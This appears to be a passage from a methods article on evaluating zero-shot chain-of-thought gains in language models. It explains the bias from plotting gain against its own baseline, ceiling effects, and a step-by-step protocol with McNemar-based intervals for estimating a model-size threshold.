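The wording of the step-by-step instruction made a large difference in 2022 but may matter less now. When Ariel and colleagues tried four versions of it on recent models, switching between them changed which of two models gained more in fewer than 2% of pairs. Switching between wordings of the direct-answer prompt changed the result in 13% of pairs on GSM8K and 9% on MATH-500. For comparisons between recent models, varying the direct-answer prompt may be more important than varying the step-by-step instruction.

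### A false slope from plotting gain against its own baseline

To see whether stronger models gain more, researchers often plot each model's gain against its direct accuracy. But they calculate the gain by subtracting direct accuracy, so an error in that measurement affects both axes. If a model scores too low on the direct test by chance, it looks weaker than it is and its gain looks larger than it is. The reverse happens if it scores too high.

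Suppose that, on an unlimited supply of questions, four models would each get 40% right when answering directly and 60% right with reasoning, so each has a true gain of 20 points. We test them on two separate samples of 100 questions. For simplicity, assume luck affects only the direct scores.

| Model | Direct, sample A | CoT, sample A | Gain, sample A | Direct, sample B | CoT, sample B | Gain, sample B |
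|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 60 | 24 | 41 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 38 | 60 | 22 | 39 | 60 | 21 |
| 3 | 42 | 60 | 18 | 39 | 60 | 21 |
| 4 | 44 | 60 | 16 | 41 | 60 | 19 |

If direct accuracy and the gain are both measured on sample A, the gain falls by exactly 1 point for every additional point of direct accuracy. Weaker models then appear to benefit more, even though the models are identical. Measuring direct accuracy on sample A and the gain on sample B makes the slope zero, because a model's luck on one sample is unrelated to its luck on the other.

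Ariel and colleagues cite a 1962 medical journal paper on this problem. They addressed it by using separate prompt templates. Every template used the same questions, so this removes luck due to the wording but not luck due to the choice of questions. Random error in the ability score can also make a real slope look flatter, so the sample used to measure ability should be large.

Using separate samples can't remove a slope caused by a ceiling. If every model gets about 95% right with reasoning, a model with 30% direct accuracy gains 65 points and one with 80% gains 15. That difference is real, but it reflects how much room each model had to improve rather than how well it reasons. Plotting both accuracies against an outside measure of ability makes this easier to see.

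### A protocol

A study that set out to find a threshold for zero-shot CoT could proceed as follows.

1. Before testing, choose the definition and the minimum gain, and write down the tasks, prompts and scoring rules. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench offers at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about 10 model families, so someone who looks through every combination will find some jumps by chance.

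2. Choose at least three model families, each with five or more sizes from the same generation and with the same kind of tuning. Run a small trial first to make sure that some models fall on each side of the expected threshold. Use models that let the evaluator switch off built-in reasoning and write the start of the reply.

3. Choose several tasks that differ in serial depth, and analyze them separately. On each one, most models should score well above the floor and well below the ceiling when they answer directly. Include some new questions that the models can't have seen in training.

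4. Give every model the same questions with zero-shot CoT, with a request for the answer alone and with a forced answer. Use several wordings for each condition, and set the length limit high enough that truncation is rare.

5. Score the replies strictly and by content. Have people check a sample, especially where the two scores disagree. For every model and condition, report how many replies had no readable answer and how many hit the length limit.

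6. Compare the conditions question by question. If the prompt turns b answers from wrong to right and c from right to wrong, out of n questions, then

   gain = (b − c) / n

   standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

McNemar's test checks whether the gain differs from zero. The 95% interval runs about two standard errors either side of the gain. If the prompt corrects 150 answers and spoils 90 out of 1,319 questions, the gain is 4.5 points and the interval is 2.3 to 6.8. The gain is clearly above zero, but the interval includes 5, so the model may or may not have passed a 5-point threshold. If the prompt changes the outcome on about a fifth of the questions, narrowing the interval to 2 points either side takes about 1,900 questions.

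7. For each family, first report the largest model whose interval lies below the minimum gain and the smallest whose interval lies above it. Interpolate between them only if the gap is small. To get an interval for the threshold, draw a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then estimate the threshold again, and do this a thousand times. To generalize beyond the tested families, resample whole families too. With only three families, that interval will be very wide.

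8. If the study also asks whether the gain rises with ability, measure ability on separate questions or with an outside index. Correct the significance tests for the number of models and tasks.

9. Report a threshold for each task, with its baseline and scale, and do not average thresholds across tasks. A result might read: "On GSM8K, measured against forced answers, this family gained more than 5 points at 3 billion parameters and above, but not at 1 billion. On CommonsenseQA, no model from 1 to 70 billion did."
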